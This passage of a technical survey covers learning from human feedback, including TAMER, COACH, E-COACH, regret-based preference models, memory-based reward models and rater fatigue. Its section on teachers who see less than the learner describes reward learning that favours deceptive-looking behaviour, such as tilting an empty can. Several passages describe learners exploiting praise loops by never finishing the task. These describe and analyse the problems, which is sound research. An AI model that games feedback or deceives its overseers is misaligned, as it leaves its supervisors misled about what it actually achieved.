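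The researchers suspect that praise again caused the trouble. All values start at 0, and when feedback is mostly positive, each update tends to raise a cell's value. The cells around the robot get the most updates, so they soon look better than distant cells, whose values are still 0. The robot stays near them, and they get still more updates. It never reaches the cells near the goal, so the teacher can't praise it there. Maps of the estimated values fit this explanation, since many distant cells had never been updated.

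Treating the task as continuing no longer gave a clear advantage with this planner. In the continuing version, 4 of the 11 robots that had found the shortest route in one of the first five runs later went back to a worse one, compared with 7 of 9 in the episodic version. The difference is in the expected direction, but with so few robots it could be due to chance (p = 0.09).

The mountain car results were similar. With the 19 fixed reward models, the continuing version beat the episodic one at every discount factor from 0.3 up, by as much as 153 steps per attempt at γ = 0.99. But the car still performed badly above γ = 0.9. It did best at γ = 0.7, although its lead of 8.4 steps over a fully myopic car was not significant.

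In a last experiment, Knox and Stone added a pit closer to the start than the goal was, and 59 people taught the robot to avoid it. The original VI-TAMER did best when the task was continuing. When the task was episodic, it was significantly less likely to reach the goal ten times than the version with the weaker planner. They suggest that the weaker planner was less likely to find the loops that gave a net positive reward. A better algorithm can therefore make the result worse if the reward favours the wrong behaviour.

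A possible remedy is to give distant cells a higher starting value, so that the learner has a reason to explore them. If the value is too high, the learner will try many actions that the teacher has already discouraged, and the teacher will think it isn't responding to the feedback. Knox and Stone mention a mild version of this idea but don't test it. They recommend myopic learning for current applications, and continuing tasks with a high discount factor for research. This fits the evidence, since the far-sighted learner succeeded reliably only in a grid small enough to recalculate in full.

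## Feedback that changes as the learner improves

A myopic learner avoids the loops that praise creates, but TAMER still works best if the teacher rates the same action the same way throughout training. People often don't do this, and may praise a clumsy move from a beginner but criticise the same move once they expect better.

### The same step after good and bad behaviour

MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, asked people on Mechanical Turk to train a virtual dog to reach a yellow tile as fast as possible without crossing any green ones. The researchers told each teacher that the dog was "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task, and showed examples. A bad dog walked straight through the green tiles, an alright dog avoided them by a needlessly long route, and a good dog took the shortest permitted route.

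The teachers rated every move on a slider, which the researchers converted to a number from −50 to 50, with 0 for doing nothing. Each teacher watched three runs. The dog behaved as described in the first two, but in the third every dog took the alright route, whatever feedback it had received. These are the ratings for the first step of that third run:

| Dog's earlier behaviour | Mean rating | Median rating |
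|---|---|---|
| Bad | +9.8 | +24 |
| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 |

Teachers who had seen a bad dog mildly praised the same step that the others criticised. The bad-dog group's feedback differed significantly from that of each of the other two groups. Tiredness could explain why teachers in earlier studies gave less feedback as training went on, but it can't explain why one group here praised a step that the others criticised.

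Comparison with past behaviour doesn't completely explain the ratings, though. A dog that took the alright route three times had become neither better nor worse, so its step should have earned about 0. Instead it got the lowest average rating, although not significantly lower than the dog that had become worse. Perhaps its teachers were annoyed that it had ignored their criticism twice. The descriptions may also have affected the ratings, since the teachers knew from the start whether they had a bad dog.

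### Why fading praise can undo learning

The same state and action therefore earn different average rewards at different stages of training, so human reward is not stationary. This violates the Q-learning theorem's condition on the mean reward. The reward also depends on the learner's progress, so it keeps changing for as long as the policy does.

A myopic TAMER learner has a different problem. It predicts how much feedback an action will get, so praise below that prediction lowers its estimate. MacGlashan and colleagues demonstrated this on a robot that was supposed to stay still whenever it saw a pink ball and drive forward if it saw only a cylinder. They used many rapid presses of the reward button to teach it to stay, then taught it to drive towards the cylinder. When they showed it both objects, it correctly stayed still, but after they rewarded it once, it drove forward.

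Suppose the model predicted 5 for staying and 4.5 for driving forward, with a step size of 0.2. A single press counts as 1, so the prediction for staying falls to 5 + 0.2 × (1 − 5) = 4.2. This is below the 4.5 for driving forward, so the teacher's praise for staying makes the robot drive forward instead.

Whether fading praise does this damage depends on how it fades. TAMER does not count silence as feedback, so the prediction stays the same if the teacher stops pressing altogether, but falls if the teacher presses once instead of five times.

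Telling teachers never to reduce their praise would prevent the problem but also rule out some useful techniques. Professional animal trainers learn to reduce praise as a good habit forms and to give more praise for larger improvements. They also reward a poor action while it is still an improvement and punish it later. MacGlashan and colleagues point out that reducing praise saves the teacher work and removes the need for separate training and working phases. They wanted an algorithm that could benefit from these techniques.

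### Comparing an action with the learner's habit

The advantage $A^\pi(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s)$ changes with the learner's habits in much the same way. Suppose three actions in a state are worth 1, 2 and 3, and the learner behaves equally well afterwards whichever it takes. The advantage of each action then depends on what the learner usually does in that state:

| Learner's habit | Value of the state | Worst action | Middle action | Best action |
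|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the worst action | 1 | 0 | +1 | +2 |
| Takes each action equally often | 2 | −1 | 0 | +1 |
| Takes the best action | 3 | −2 | −1 | 0 |

A learner that usually takes the worst action receives +1 for taking the middle one, while a learner that usually takes the best action receives −1 for it. Praise for the best action fades from +2 to 0 as that action becomes a habit, and larger improvements receive more praise. A teacher who gave the advantage as feedback would therefore use all the animal trainers' techniques.

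Advantages average to zero over the actions the learner takes, so feedback that matched them exactly would contain as much blame as praise. Almost all the TAMER teachers gave more praise than blame. The advantage explains how feedback changes with the learner's habits better than it explains the overall level of praise.

### From the policy gradient to COACH

COACH stands for Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans. In an ordinary actor-critic learner, a component called the critic estimates how much better or worse each action was than expected, but in COACH a person does this.

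The update comes from a standard result called the policy gradient theorem. Let $\rho$ be the discounted reward that the learner can expect from the start, and let $w$ be the parameters of its policy. The direction of change in $w$ that raises $\rho$ fastest is

$$\nabla_w \rho = \sum_s d^\pi(s)\sum_a \nabla_w \pi_w(a\mid s)\,Q^\pi(s,a)$$

where $d^\pi(s)$ measures how often the learner visits state $s$, with later visits discounted. No learner can add this up over every state and action in a large task. But multiplying and dividing each term by $\pi_w(a\mid s)$ turns the sum into an average over the actions the learner really takes:

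$$\nabla_w \rho = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\nabla_w \pi_w(a\mid s)}{\pi_w(a\mid s)}\,Q^\pi(s,a)\right] = \mathbb{E}\left[\nabla_w \ln \pi_w(a\mid s)\,Q^\pi(s,a)\right]$$

After each action, the learner can therefore move $w$ a small step in the direction given by the bracketed expression. Replacing $Q^\pi$ with the teacher's feedback $f$ gives the COACH update, $w \leftarrow w + \alpha f\,\nabla_w \ln \pi_w(a\mid s)$.

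Subtracting any amount $v(s)$ that is the same for every action in a state makes no difference on average. The probabilities of the actions always add up to 1, so

$$\sum_a \nabla_w \pi_w(a\mid s)\,v(s) = v(s)\,\nabla_w 1 = 0$$

Suppose a learner takes the three actions above equally often, and its policy has one adjustable preference for each. On average, ratings of 1, 2 and 3 have the same effect as ratings of −1, 0 and +1: they raise the preference for the best action by α/3 per step and lower the preference for the worst by the same amount. But because 1, 2 and 3 are all positive, each rating raises the preference for the action just taken, even the worst one, and the learner needs many samples before its preferences reflect the average effect. Advantage feedback, here −1, 0 and +1, lowers the preference for the worst action the first time the learner takes it.

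MacGlashan and colleagues conclude that COACH converges to a local optimum, a policy that no small change can improve, if the teacher's feedback satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}[f] = Q^\pi(s,a) - v(s)$$

This is demanding for the teacher because the action value $Q^\pi$ depends on what the learner will do afterwards, so the teacher has to know the learner's current policy in later states too. The researchers acknowledge that exact feedback would require looking inside the learner, and that a real teacher has to estimate the policy by watching.

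The sizes of the ratings matter as well. *Deep COACH*, the neural-network version from *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, accepts only −1, 0 or +1, so the teacher can indicate the direction of a change but not its importance. If each state has its own parameters, ratings with the right sign still push the policy the right way on average. In a neural network, states share parameters, so many trivial corrections can outweigh one serious one, and the proof no longer applies.

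### Tests with simulated teachers and a robot

MacGlashan and colleagues compared COACH with Q-learning and TAMER in a simulated 8-by-5 grid. The start and goal were at opposite ends of the bottom row, and the six cells between them were forbidden. A program gave the learners one of three kinds of feedback. Task reward was +5 at the goal, −1 in a forbidden cell and 0 elsewhere. Action feedback added +1 for every correct move. For advantage feedback, the program calculated the values from the learner's current policy. The researchers ran each combination of algorithm and feedback 99 times.

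| Feedback | Q-learning | TAMER | COACH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward | Best | Sometimes failed | Poor |
| Action feedback | Poor, because it avoided finishing | Best | Slightly behind TAMER |
| Advantage | 14% of runs still bad after 100 episodes | 29% of runs never improved | Best |

COACH did poorly with the task reward because each signal affected only the latest action. It learned reasonably well with an eligibility trace, a running record of recent actions that lets feedback affect earlier actions too.

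Each algorithm did best with the feedback it was designed for, as expected when a program can calculate that feedback exactly. The more useful result is that COACH also did well with action feedback, which doesn't change as the learner improves. The comparison with TAMER is less reliable because, according to the published formula, the simplified TAMER in this test added up all the ratings of an action, whereas the original predicts their level.

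The researchers then taught five behaviours to a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot with a camera that chose one of five actions every 33 milliseconds. The teacher gave −1, +1 or +4 with a game controller. COACH applied each signal to what the robot had been doing about 0.2 seconds earlier, and used a trace to spread it over the actions before that. (*Deep COACH* used a delay of just over a second, because its task had slower steps.)

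COACH learned all five behaviours, each in under two minutes. In three, the robot only had to respond to the ball, for example by following it or hiding from it. For the fourth, the teacher trained the robot to approach the ball and then turn away from it, and did the same separately with the cylinder. When both objects were present, the robot went back and forth between them.

The fifth behaviour was to drive to the cylinder. The teacher first trained the robot to follow the ball, then used the ball to lead it to the cylinder and gave a single reward of +4. Afterwards the robot drove to the cylinder without the ball.

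TAMER learned only the three simple behaviours. It kept forgetting what it had learned about the ball while the teacher was training it on the cylinder, which supports the argument about fading praise. Its failure to learn when the teacher used the ball as a lure is weaker evidence, because the two algorithms assigned credit over different time spans. For a +4, COACH's trace kept 99.99% of its strength from one step to the next, so an action from two minutes earlier still got about 70% as much credit as the latest one. TAMER credited only actions between 0.2 and 0.8 seconds old.

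The teacher was one of the researchers and deliberately used the techniques that COACH was built for. The study shows that an expert can train a real robot with COACH very quickly, but not how well an untrained person would do.

### E-COACH and its three proofs

A new user might give any of several kinds of feedback, so a learner that handled all of them would be useful. Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021), in *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, propose a version called E-COACH, for episodic COACH, and offer proofs for three kinds of feedback. At step $t$ of an episode it makes two updates:

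$$e \leftarrow e + \nabla_w \ln \pi_w(a_t\mid s_t), \qquad w \leftarrow w + \alpha\gamma^t f\,e$$

The trace $e$ starts at zero in each episode and never fades, so every signal changes the policy for all the actions taken so far. The factor $\gamma^t$ gives less weight to later feedback. The original COACH lacks this factor, so it can learn a route that is best at γ = 1 but not at the γ in use. In one example from Shah and colleagues, going left is worth 4 + 10γ and going right is worth 10. Right is better when γ is below 0.6, but COACH would still learn to go left.

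**Reward feedback.** The teacher gives the immediate reward $R(s,a)$ at each step. Regrouping the updates over an episode shows that each action's gradient is multiplied by the discounted sum of the feedback from that action onwards. The average of this sum is $Q^\pi(s,a)$, so E-COACH follows the policy gradient on average. It therefore converges to a local optimum or a saddle point, where the gradient is zero but some changes would still improve the policy. Shah and colleagues add that people don't typically give this kind of feedback.

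**Advantage feedback.** The teacher sends $A^\pi(s,a)$ for the learner's current policy. The advantages of later actions average to zero under that policy, so only the current action's advantage remains in the expected sum. E-COACH therefore follows the policy gradient again, with the same limits on the policies it can converge to.

**Policy feedback.** The teacher has a policy in mind and sends 1 if the learner's action matches it and 0 otherwise. Shah and colleagues argue that the learner can earn the most feedback only by matching the teacher every time, for a total of

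$$1 + \gamma + \gamma^2 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}$$

They then prove that a policy that is nearly optimal for the feedback is also nearly optimal for the task. If the policy's differences from an optimal one, summed over the states visited, total at most $\delta$, it loses at most $W\delta$ of the task's reward. Here $W$ is the larger, in absolute value, of the best and worst possible values of the starting state.

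However, this proof assumes E-COACH has already found a policy within δ of the best. The gradient argument doesn't justify that assumption, because it guarantees only a local optimum or a saddle point, which may be far from the best. A smaller flaw is that the bound should define $W$ as the largest value anywhere in the task, since a state near a reward can be worth much more than a starting state far from it.

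The proof for policy feedback also fails if reaching the goal ends the episode. In the 30-cell grid, finishing in 19 correct moves at γ = 0.99 earns

$$\frac{1-0.99^{19}}{1-0.99} \approx 17.4$$

while alternating forever between right and wrong moves earns

$$1 + 0.99^2 + 0.99^4 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-0.99^2} \approx 50.3$$

The policy that earns the most from the feedback therefore never finishes the task. In the last cell before the goal, finishing earns 1, while stepping back and forth forever earns $\gamma/(1-\gamma^2)$, which is larger for any discount factor γ above about 0.62, not only for values close to 1. If the robot started again after reaching the goal, it could earn 100 by always matching the teacher, and this objection would no longer apply.

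In simulations in a ten-by-ten grid, Shah and colleagues found that both E-COACH and Q-learning earned high rewards with all three kinds of feedback. MacGlashan and colleagues, however, had found that Q-learning delayed finishing when it got +1 for every correct move. The proof is still wrong despite the good results in one grid, because the calculation above is a counterexample.

All three proofs also assume a consistent teacher, who sends exactly the right number every time. Random errors that average to zero would only slow the learner down, but a generous teacher, who adds the same amount $c$ to every advantage, causes more trouble in E-COACH than in basic COACH. In COACH without a trace, $c$ is the same for every action, so it cancels out on average. E-COACH credits each action with all the later feedback, so $c$ acts as an extra reward for every further step. In the grid, where each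 move has a reward of −1, a $c$ greater than 1 makes it worthwhile never to reach the goal. The long trace that lets E-COACH learn from immediate rewards therefore also makes it vulnerable to generosity, which is common in human teachers.

### Regret as an explanation of people's choices

Comparisons between clips give further evidence of how people judge behaviour. The backflip researchers assumed that people prefer the clip with the higher total reward. Suppose the robot starts ten moves from the goal and takes two steps towards it in one clip and two steps away from it in another. The coded reward is −1 for every step except the one that reaches the goal, which earns 0. Neither clip reaches the goal, so both total −2, and the researchers' model predicts that people will choose each clip equally often.

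Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose that people instead choose the clip with less regret, meaning the one that falls less short of the best possible behaviour. Where every move has a certain result, the regret of a clip is

$$V^*(\text{start}) - \left[\text{reward during the clip} + V^*(\text{end})\right]$$

where $V^*$ is the value of a state under the best policy. The starting cell is worth −9, because only the first nine of the ten moves to the goal cost anything. Two steps towards the goal lead to a cell worth −7, so that clip has a regret of −9 − (−2 − 7) = 0. Two steps away lead to a cell worth −11, which gives a regret of 4. With the same formula that turned total rewards into probabilities, the model predicts that people will choose the clip towards the goal 98% of the time.

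The researchers collected 1,812 choices from 50 people who compared clips of a delivery van in a ten-by-ten grid. The regret model predicted these choices modestly better than the total-reward model. It gave people's answers a typical probability of 57% (an average loss of 0.57), compared with 54% (0.62) for total reward and 50% (0.69) for guessing. The researchers had chosen some of the pairs specifically to help the total-reward model learn, so the comparison did not favour regret. Rewards learned with the regret model also led to near-optimal driving more often when there were few choices to learn from.

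These results support the idea that people consider where a move leads. They don't show that people compare it with the learner's habits, because the standard in this formula is the best policy, which stays the same throughout training. Cho, Ju and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-labeled Preference Learning*, argue that a regret score should also depend on the policy that produced the clip. A good move by a clumsy robot may lead to a bad result because of its later mistakes, and a program that assumes the best policy may blame chance instead. For the middle of the three actions, the proposals give different scores:

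| Score | Formula | Learner usually takes the worst action | Learner usually takes the best action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advantage, as in COACH | $Q^\pi - V^\pi$ | +1 | −1 |
| Negative regret, best behaviour afterwards | $Q^* - V^*$ | −1 | −1 |
| Negative regret, learner's own behaviour afterwards | $Q^\pi - V^*$ | −1, or less if it makes mistakes later | −1, or less if it makes mistakes later |

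Only the advantage changes sign as the learner improves, like the ratings of the virtual dog. A choice between two single moves from the same state can't test whether a person's feedback follows the advantage, because the value that the person subtracts is the same for both moves and cancels out. Ratings with a zero point, like those for the dog, are more informative.

A learner can also go wrong by using regret scores as ordinary rewards. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, show that a program that assumes people compare total rewards will learn the optimal advantage $Q^* - V^*$ if they actually compare regret. The exact optimal advantage is harmless as a reward, though, because the best action in every state scores 0 and all others score less, so no loop can earn a positive total.

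A program that learns these scores from a limited number of choices makes errors, so some loops may have a total score above 0. In 1,080 simulated runs, the researchers compared a learner that added up the scores with a myopic one that took the highest-scoring action. The two performed differently in 75 runs, and in 73 of these the researchers could predict the better one from whether the best loop had a positive total and whether the correct policy was supposed to finish. A myopic learner is simpler and avoids the problem, for the same reason as in TAMER.

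### Work since 2025

The regret model assumes that people can recognise the best behaviour. *SP3O* (2026) argues that they may not know enough about the task to do so, and proposes a compromise that combines the reward in a clip with an estimate of how promising the clip's final move is. For example, a novice may well be able to tell that a car is about to crash without knowing the best way to drive it.

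People can also learn to judge the way an algorithm expects. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) showed some people the regret or total reward of each clip, trained others to judge by one of these measures, and changed only the wording of the question for a third group. The first two methods made people's choices closely match the intended measure. Changing the wording helped only in some cases, and people trained in one task did not always apply the method in a new one, possibly because they found it tiring. Good instructions might therefore make COACH's teachers more accurate, but these experiments tested comparisons, not praise that changes as the learner improves.

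*A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (Kim, Cho and colleagues, 2026) uses regret to train language models. With the larger of two models, its method scored 60.1% on Arena-Hard, a test in which another model judges the answers. DPO, a standard way of training directly on preferences, scored 44.5%, but KTO, which doesn't use regret, scored 63.9%. KTO also beat the regret method with the smaller model. These results are evidence about a training method rather than about how people judge, because models wrote the answers in the training data and the "preference" in the mathematics tasks was for the correct answer.

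Live ratings remain hard to interpret. In the study behind *Pref-GUIDE*, 50 people rated learners playing three games, and nearly identical behaviour at different moments in the same run often got very different ratings. Rising expectations could cause this, but so could inattention or delay, and the ratings alone don't show which.

The mathematical problem is also unsolved for learners that estimate action values. Shah and colleagues explain that when Q-learning gets advantage feedback, the policy and the reward change each other, so both have to converge together. They suggest reducing the step size carefully, but leave the proof to future work. In 2026, Bahrpeyma still describes the relationship between the reward's speed of adaptation and the learner's stability as unresolved.

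## Judgements that depend on history or on the teacher's state

The same action can deserve praise once and blame a moment later, even when the learner's habits and the teacher's standards stay the same. Suppose a household robot spends two time steps beside a plant each morning, and at each step it can water the plant or wait. The teacher gives +1 for the first watering and −1 for a second, because too much water harms the roots. If the robot's state records only that it is beside the plant, the same action in the same state earns both ratings.

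Without memory, the robot has to follow the same rule at both steps. It earns 1 − 1 = 0 if it always waters and 0 if it always waits. If it waters with probability $p$ at each step, its average reward is

$$\left[1-(1-p)^2\right] - p^2 = 2p(1-p)$$

The bracket is the probability that it waters at least once, and $p^2$ is the probability that it waters twice. The best choice is $p = 1/2$, which earns 0.5. A coin toss therefore beats both deterministic policies, which can't happen in a finite MDP. Even so, the plant gets no water on a quarter of mornings and too much on another quarter.

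Adding one bit to the state, 0 before the first watering and 1 afterwards, solves the problem. The two waterings become actions in different states, so the robot can earn the full 1 by watering once. But each bit doubles the number of states, so with one bit per plant, $n$ plants multiply it by $2^n$. In the 30-cell grid, ten plants would give 30,720 states and twenty would give over 31 million. A well-chosen memory can be much smaller. If the robot always waters the plants in the same order, it only has to count how many it has watered, so ten plants need 11 values instead of 1,024.

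### Where the dependence comes from

Memory repairs the plant example because the robot's own actions determine which rating it gets. Ratings can vary for other reasons too:

| Why the ratings differ | Example | Does memory help? |
|---|---|---|
| The task depends on what has already happened | A second watering harms the plant | Yes |
| The teacher sees something the learner doesn't | A neighbour has already watered the plant | Only if the learner's earlier observations reveal it; otherwise it needs a sensor |
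| The learner sees something the teacher doesn't | The watering can was empty | No, the teacher needs a better view |
| The teacher's mood, energy or standards change | A tired teacher praises less | Only if the change follows from something the learner can record |

Early, Bewley and colleagues (2022) point out in *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning* that the mathematics is the same whether the hidden fact is in the teacher's mind or in a part of the world that only the teacher can see. In both cases, their method can recover the fact only if it follows from the states and actions so far.

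### Tasks that no Markovian reward can express

For some tasks, the learner needs history-dependent judgements. Suppose the robot passes two plants and should water exactly one of them, but it doesn't matter which. Let $w$ be the extra reward for watering the second plant instead of passing it by. If the state doesn't record what happened at the first plant, $w$ is the same whether or not the robot watered it. No reward function can then work, because $w$ must be positive for watering only the second plant to earn more than watering neither, and negative for watering only the first to earn more than watering both.

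*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) proved that such tasks exist, using an example with this structure. Another of its examples is a robot in a grid that may go in any direction but must never change direction. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) explains why no Markovian reward can express this task. If "always left" and "always up" are both best policies, then left and up are both best moves in every cell, so a robot that zigzags between them scores just as well. For the same reason, no Markovian reward makes playing rock, paper and scissors with equal probability the only best policy.

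Abel and colleagues generated random tasks in small environments, most with four states and three actions, defining each task as a set of acceptable policies. In nearly every setting they tried, some tasks had no Markovian reward. They also found an efficient procedure that, for a known finite environment, either produces a suitable reward or shows that none exists.

The limit applies only to the states the designer has chosen. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) notes that a richer state can resolve such counterexamples. In the two-plant example, it is enough to add one bit that records whether the robot has watered the first plant.

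A coded reward can include that bit, but an engineer has to realise that it matters. *RLAF* (2025) replaces the human judge with an automaton, a simple program that moves through a fixed set of stages as the task progresses and uses them to pick the better of two clips. This works well when somebody can define the stages, such as "has the key" and "has reached the treasure". Early and colleagues give gymnastics as a harder case, because a judge can recognise each manoeuvre but nobody can easily define where it starts and ends. A person who watches the whole routine remembers what came before without being told what to remember. This gives the human teacher an advantage over a coded reward, provided that the learner can use such judgements.

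### Reward models with memory

Early and colleagues train a reward model that learns what to remember. The input is a set of complete runs, each with a total score. The model goes through a run step by step and carries a short list of numbers, $h$, from each step to the next:

$$h_{t+1} = \delta(h_t, s_t, a_t), \qquad r_t = R(s_t, a_t, h_{t+1})$$

Training adjusts both functions until the predicted rewards $r_t$ add up to roughly the right score for each run. The learner then receives a reward for every step, along with $h$, which it adds to its state. If the robot got only the reward, it would be punished for the second watering without being able to tell it from the first.

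In one test, a learner moved around a square for 100 steps. It received a reward of 1 for each step in a treasure zone, but only after it had collected a key from another zone. The state contained only the learner's position, not whether it had the key. The mean squared error in the predicted total reward was 0.39 for the researchers' preferred model and 7.76 for a model without memory. On five tasks, policies trained with the preferred model came close to those trained with the true reward and the true hidden information, and on two of the tasks they did better.

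A computer program supplied exact scores for several thousand runs per task, far more than most people would be willing to judge. The model tolerated errors fairly well. On most measures, at least 30% of the scores had to be swapped between runs before it performed as badly as the memoryless model with correct scores. The method assumes that everything hidden depends only on the current run, because $h$ resets at the start of each run. If the robot watered the plant yesterday evening, the model can't take that into account.

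Kim, Park and colleagues (2023), in *Preference Transformer*, used real people's choices between pairs of clips, although the people were the researchers themselves. Their model gives each step a reward $\hat r_t$ that can depend on everything earlier in the clip. It also gives each step a weight $w_t$, because people pay special attention to striking moments, such as a fall. It predicts that people will tend to choose the clip with the higher value of

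$$\sum_t w_t\,\hat r_t$$

The table compares policies trained on different rewards. The arm results are success rates in percent, and the others are scores where 100 is expert performance.

| Simulated task | Coded reward | Model without memory | Earlier model with memory | Preference Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged robot in a maze | 59 | 20 | 24 | 49 |
| Hopping and walking | 84 | 62 | 71 | 84 |
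| Robot arm | 79 | 73 | 69 | 75 |

Each set of choices took ten minutes or less for most tasks, and one to two hours for the rest. The results are impressive for so little human time, but memory can't fully explain them, because the earlier model also had memory and it barely beat the memoryless one in the mazes and did worse on the arm. The Preference Transformer did well even when a program chose between clips by adding up ordinary Markovian rewards. Its weights or its network design probably account for part of the gain.

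A double backflip is better evidence that memory helps, because the reward has to reflect how many times the robot has already turned. A simulated one-legged robot learned it from 300 comparisons with a reward model that calculates each reward from a fixed number of past steps, but failed to learn it with a Markovian reward model. The model with memory still assumes that everything relevant happened recently.

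### Scoring or comparing whole runs

With the whole-episode scores of Elahi and colleagues, nobody has to divide the judgement among the steps. The program describes each run $\tau$ by a list of features $\phi(\tau)$ and estimates a set of weights $\mathbf{w}_i$ for each possible score $i$, from 0 to $K-1$:

$$P(\text{score}=i) = \frac{e^{\mathbf{w}_i\cdot\phi(\tau)}}{\sum_{j=0}^{K-1} e^{\mathbf{w}_j\cdot\phi(\tau)}}$$

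The output is an expected score for any run, plus a bonus for uncertainty that encourages the learner to explore. Elahi and colleagues proved that the regret over $N$ episodes grows roughly in proportion to $\sqrt{N}$. They tested the method in an eight-by-eight grid, where a robot had to collect three coins and reach a goal without entering a dangerous cell. The robot learned the task with both four and six score levels, but it learned more slowly when some scores were random.

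The proof assumes that the designer knows the transition probabilities and has chosen features that determine how likely each score is. In the experiment, the features included one indicator per coin, so the designer had already supplied the memory bits that matter. The researchers also considered only policies that choose each move from the current state, to keep the calculation manageable. A program gave the scores. At 0.8 seconds per step, the speed used in Knox and Stone's grid, a person would need about 67 hours to watch the 6,000 episodes of 50 steps.

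*A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Swamy, Dann and colleagues, 2024) presents SPO, a method that uses neither features nor a reward model. SPO compares each new run with the learner's recent runs, usually 10 to 100 of them. A run that wins seven comparisons and loses three gets a reward of (7 − 3)/10 = 0.4, which the program divides equally among its steps. Much like an action's advantage, the reward for the same run falls as the learner improves.

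In one test, the learner had to collect as much reward as possible while collecting no more than a fixed amount, $r_{\max}$, in the last quarter of the run. A learner that collects reward at a steady rate can get at most $4r_{\max}$ in total, so to get more it must slow down in the last quarter. SPO consistently exceeded $4r_{\max}$, while a method with a reward model often struggled to. That reward model had no memory, so the test doesn't show whether SPO would beat a method whose reward model had one.

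SPO doesn't assume that judgements fit any reward function, or even that they form a consistent ranking, so it can handle a group of people who together prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. It does assume that comparisons take little effort to get. A program made them in these experiments, but a person would have to judge at least ten pairs for every new run. SPO also has no model to average out mistakes, and on some tasks it did noticeably worse than the method that used a reward model when the researchers reversed some of the choices at random.

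### When the teacher sees less than the learner

None of these methods helps if the teacher can't see what matters. Suppose the teacher watches from a doorway and sees the robot tilt the watering can, but can't see whether any water comes out. Watering the plant is worth 1 to the teacher, and tilting an empty can is worth 0. If the teacher believes that 90% of tilts deliver water, a tilt looks worth 0.9 whether or not the can is empty. Filling the can takes time, which the teacher does notice and values at -0.2.

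| What the robot does | True value | Teacher's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Fills the can and waters the plant | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Tilts an empty can | 0 | 0.9 |

The robot therefore learns to tilt an empty can, even though the teacher is sincere and always applies the same standard. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) proved that ordinary learning from comparisons favours the policy that looks best to the teacher. If that policy isn't truly the best, it makes the teacher overestimate the results, as tilting the empty can does, or it sacrifices some performance to make a good impression, or both. A robot that carried every plant to the doorway before watering it would be sacrificing performance in this way. The proof covers cases in which the teacher always sees the same thing in the same situation.

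A program that knew exactly what the teacher believed could correct for some of this, but not always. From the ratings in the example, it could work out only that

$$0.9\,v_{\text{full}} + 0.1\,v_{\text{empty}} = 0.9$$

where $v_{\text{full}}$ and $v_{\text{empty}}$ are the values of tilting a full and an empty can. This fits the true values of 1 and 0, but it also fits 0.9 for both, which would mean that the teacher doesn't care about the water. More ratings from the doorway can't settle the question, while one look at the soil can.

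### Tired teachers and changing moods

Lindner and El-Assady point out that a person's energy, motivation and knowledge can change during a session. A study of text labelling suggests how large such changes can be. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues, 2026), three native speakers of Setswana sorted 3,565 tweets into five categories, such as positive, negative and neutral. Their agreement, measured by a statistic called kappa (1 for perfect agreement, 0 for the level expected by chance), fell from 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the seventh. With five categories, this means two annotators chose the same label about 94% of the time at first and 68% at the end.

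As the work went on, two of the three annotators also gave the same label many times in a row more often, which suggests inattention. Neither tweet length nor labelling speed explained the decline. The best predictor was the time between the annotators' labels for the same tweet. Kappa was 0.98 for tweets that all three labelled within a minute of one another, and 0.65 for those they labelled more than a day apart. Abdulmumin and colleagues suggest that university deadlines spread the later work over more days. However, annotators who label the same tweet within a minute may be sitting together and talking, so 0.98 could overstate their consistency.

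Raters can also agree with each other because the same change has affected them all. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, argue that effects of mood average out if they are independent and centred on a stable preference, but not if most raters are in the same unusual state for a long time. Suppose a rested person prefers clip A to clip B 70% of the time, and a tired person only 40%. If a fifth of the choices come from tired people, A is chosen 64% of the time. If four fifths do, A is chosen only 46% of the time, and a reward model would learn that B is better. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk present a plan for testing this hypothesis but have not yet measured such an effect. A designer could look for one by showing people some of the same clips again at different times of day.

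Whether a learner can allow for a teacher's state depends on what causes that state. If the teacher gets annoyed after three mistakes in a row, the learner's record contains the cause. If the teacher tires steadily over an hour, the learner only needs to track the time. If the teacher slept badly, nothing in the record shows it, so someone has to ask the teacher.

Kausik, Mutti and colleagues (2024), in *A Theoretical Framework for Partially-Observed Reward States in RLHF*, analyse teachers whose hidden state depends on the interaction so far. Their algorithms use feedback from one or more points in each run to learn a policy with a bound on its regret. If a learner treated the entire history as its state, the number of possible states would grow exponentially with the length of the run. For some of their algorithms, the part of the regret bound that depends on the size of the task grows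 only polynomially.

One of their examples is a combination lock that clicks after each digit, as long as every digit so far is correct. With six dials of ten digits there are a million combinations, but someone who hears every click needs at most 60 tries. A teacher who nods at each step of a mathematical proof until the first error gives the same kind of help. Feedback during the run can therefore greatly reduce the number of tries, even though it depends on history. These results are theoretical and involved no human teachers. They also assume that the same history always produces each hidden state with the same probability, which isn't true of a teacher who is unusually tired for a week.

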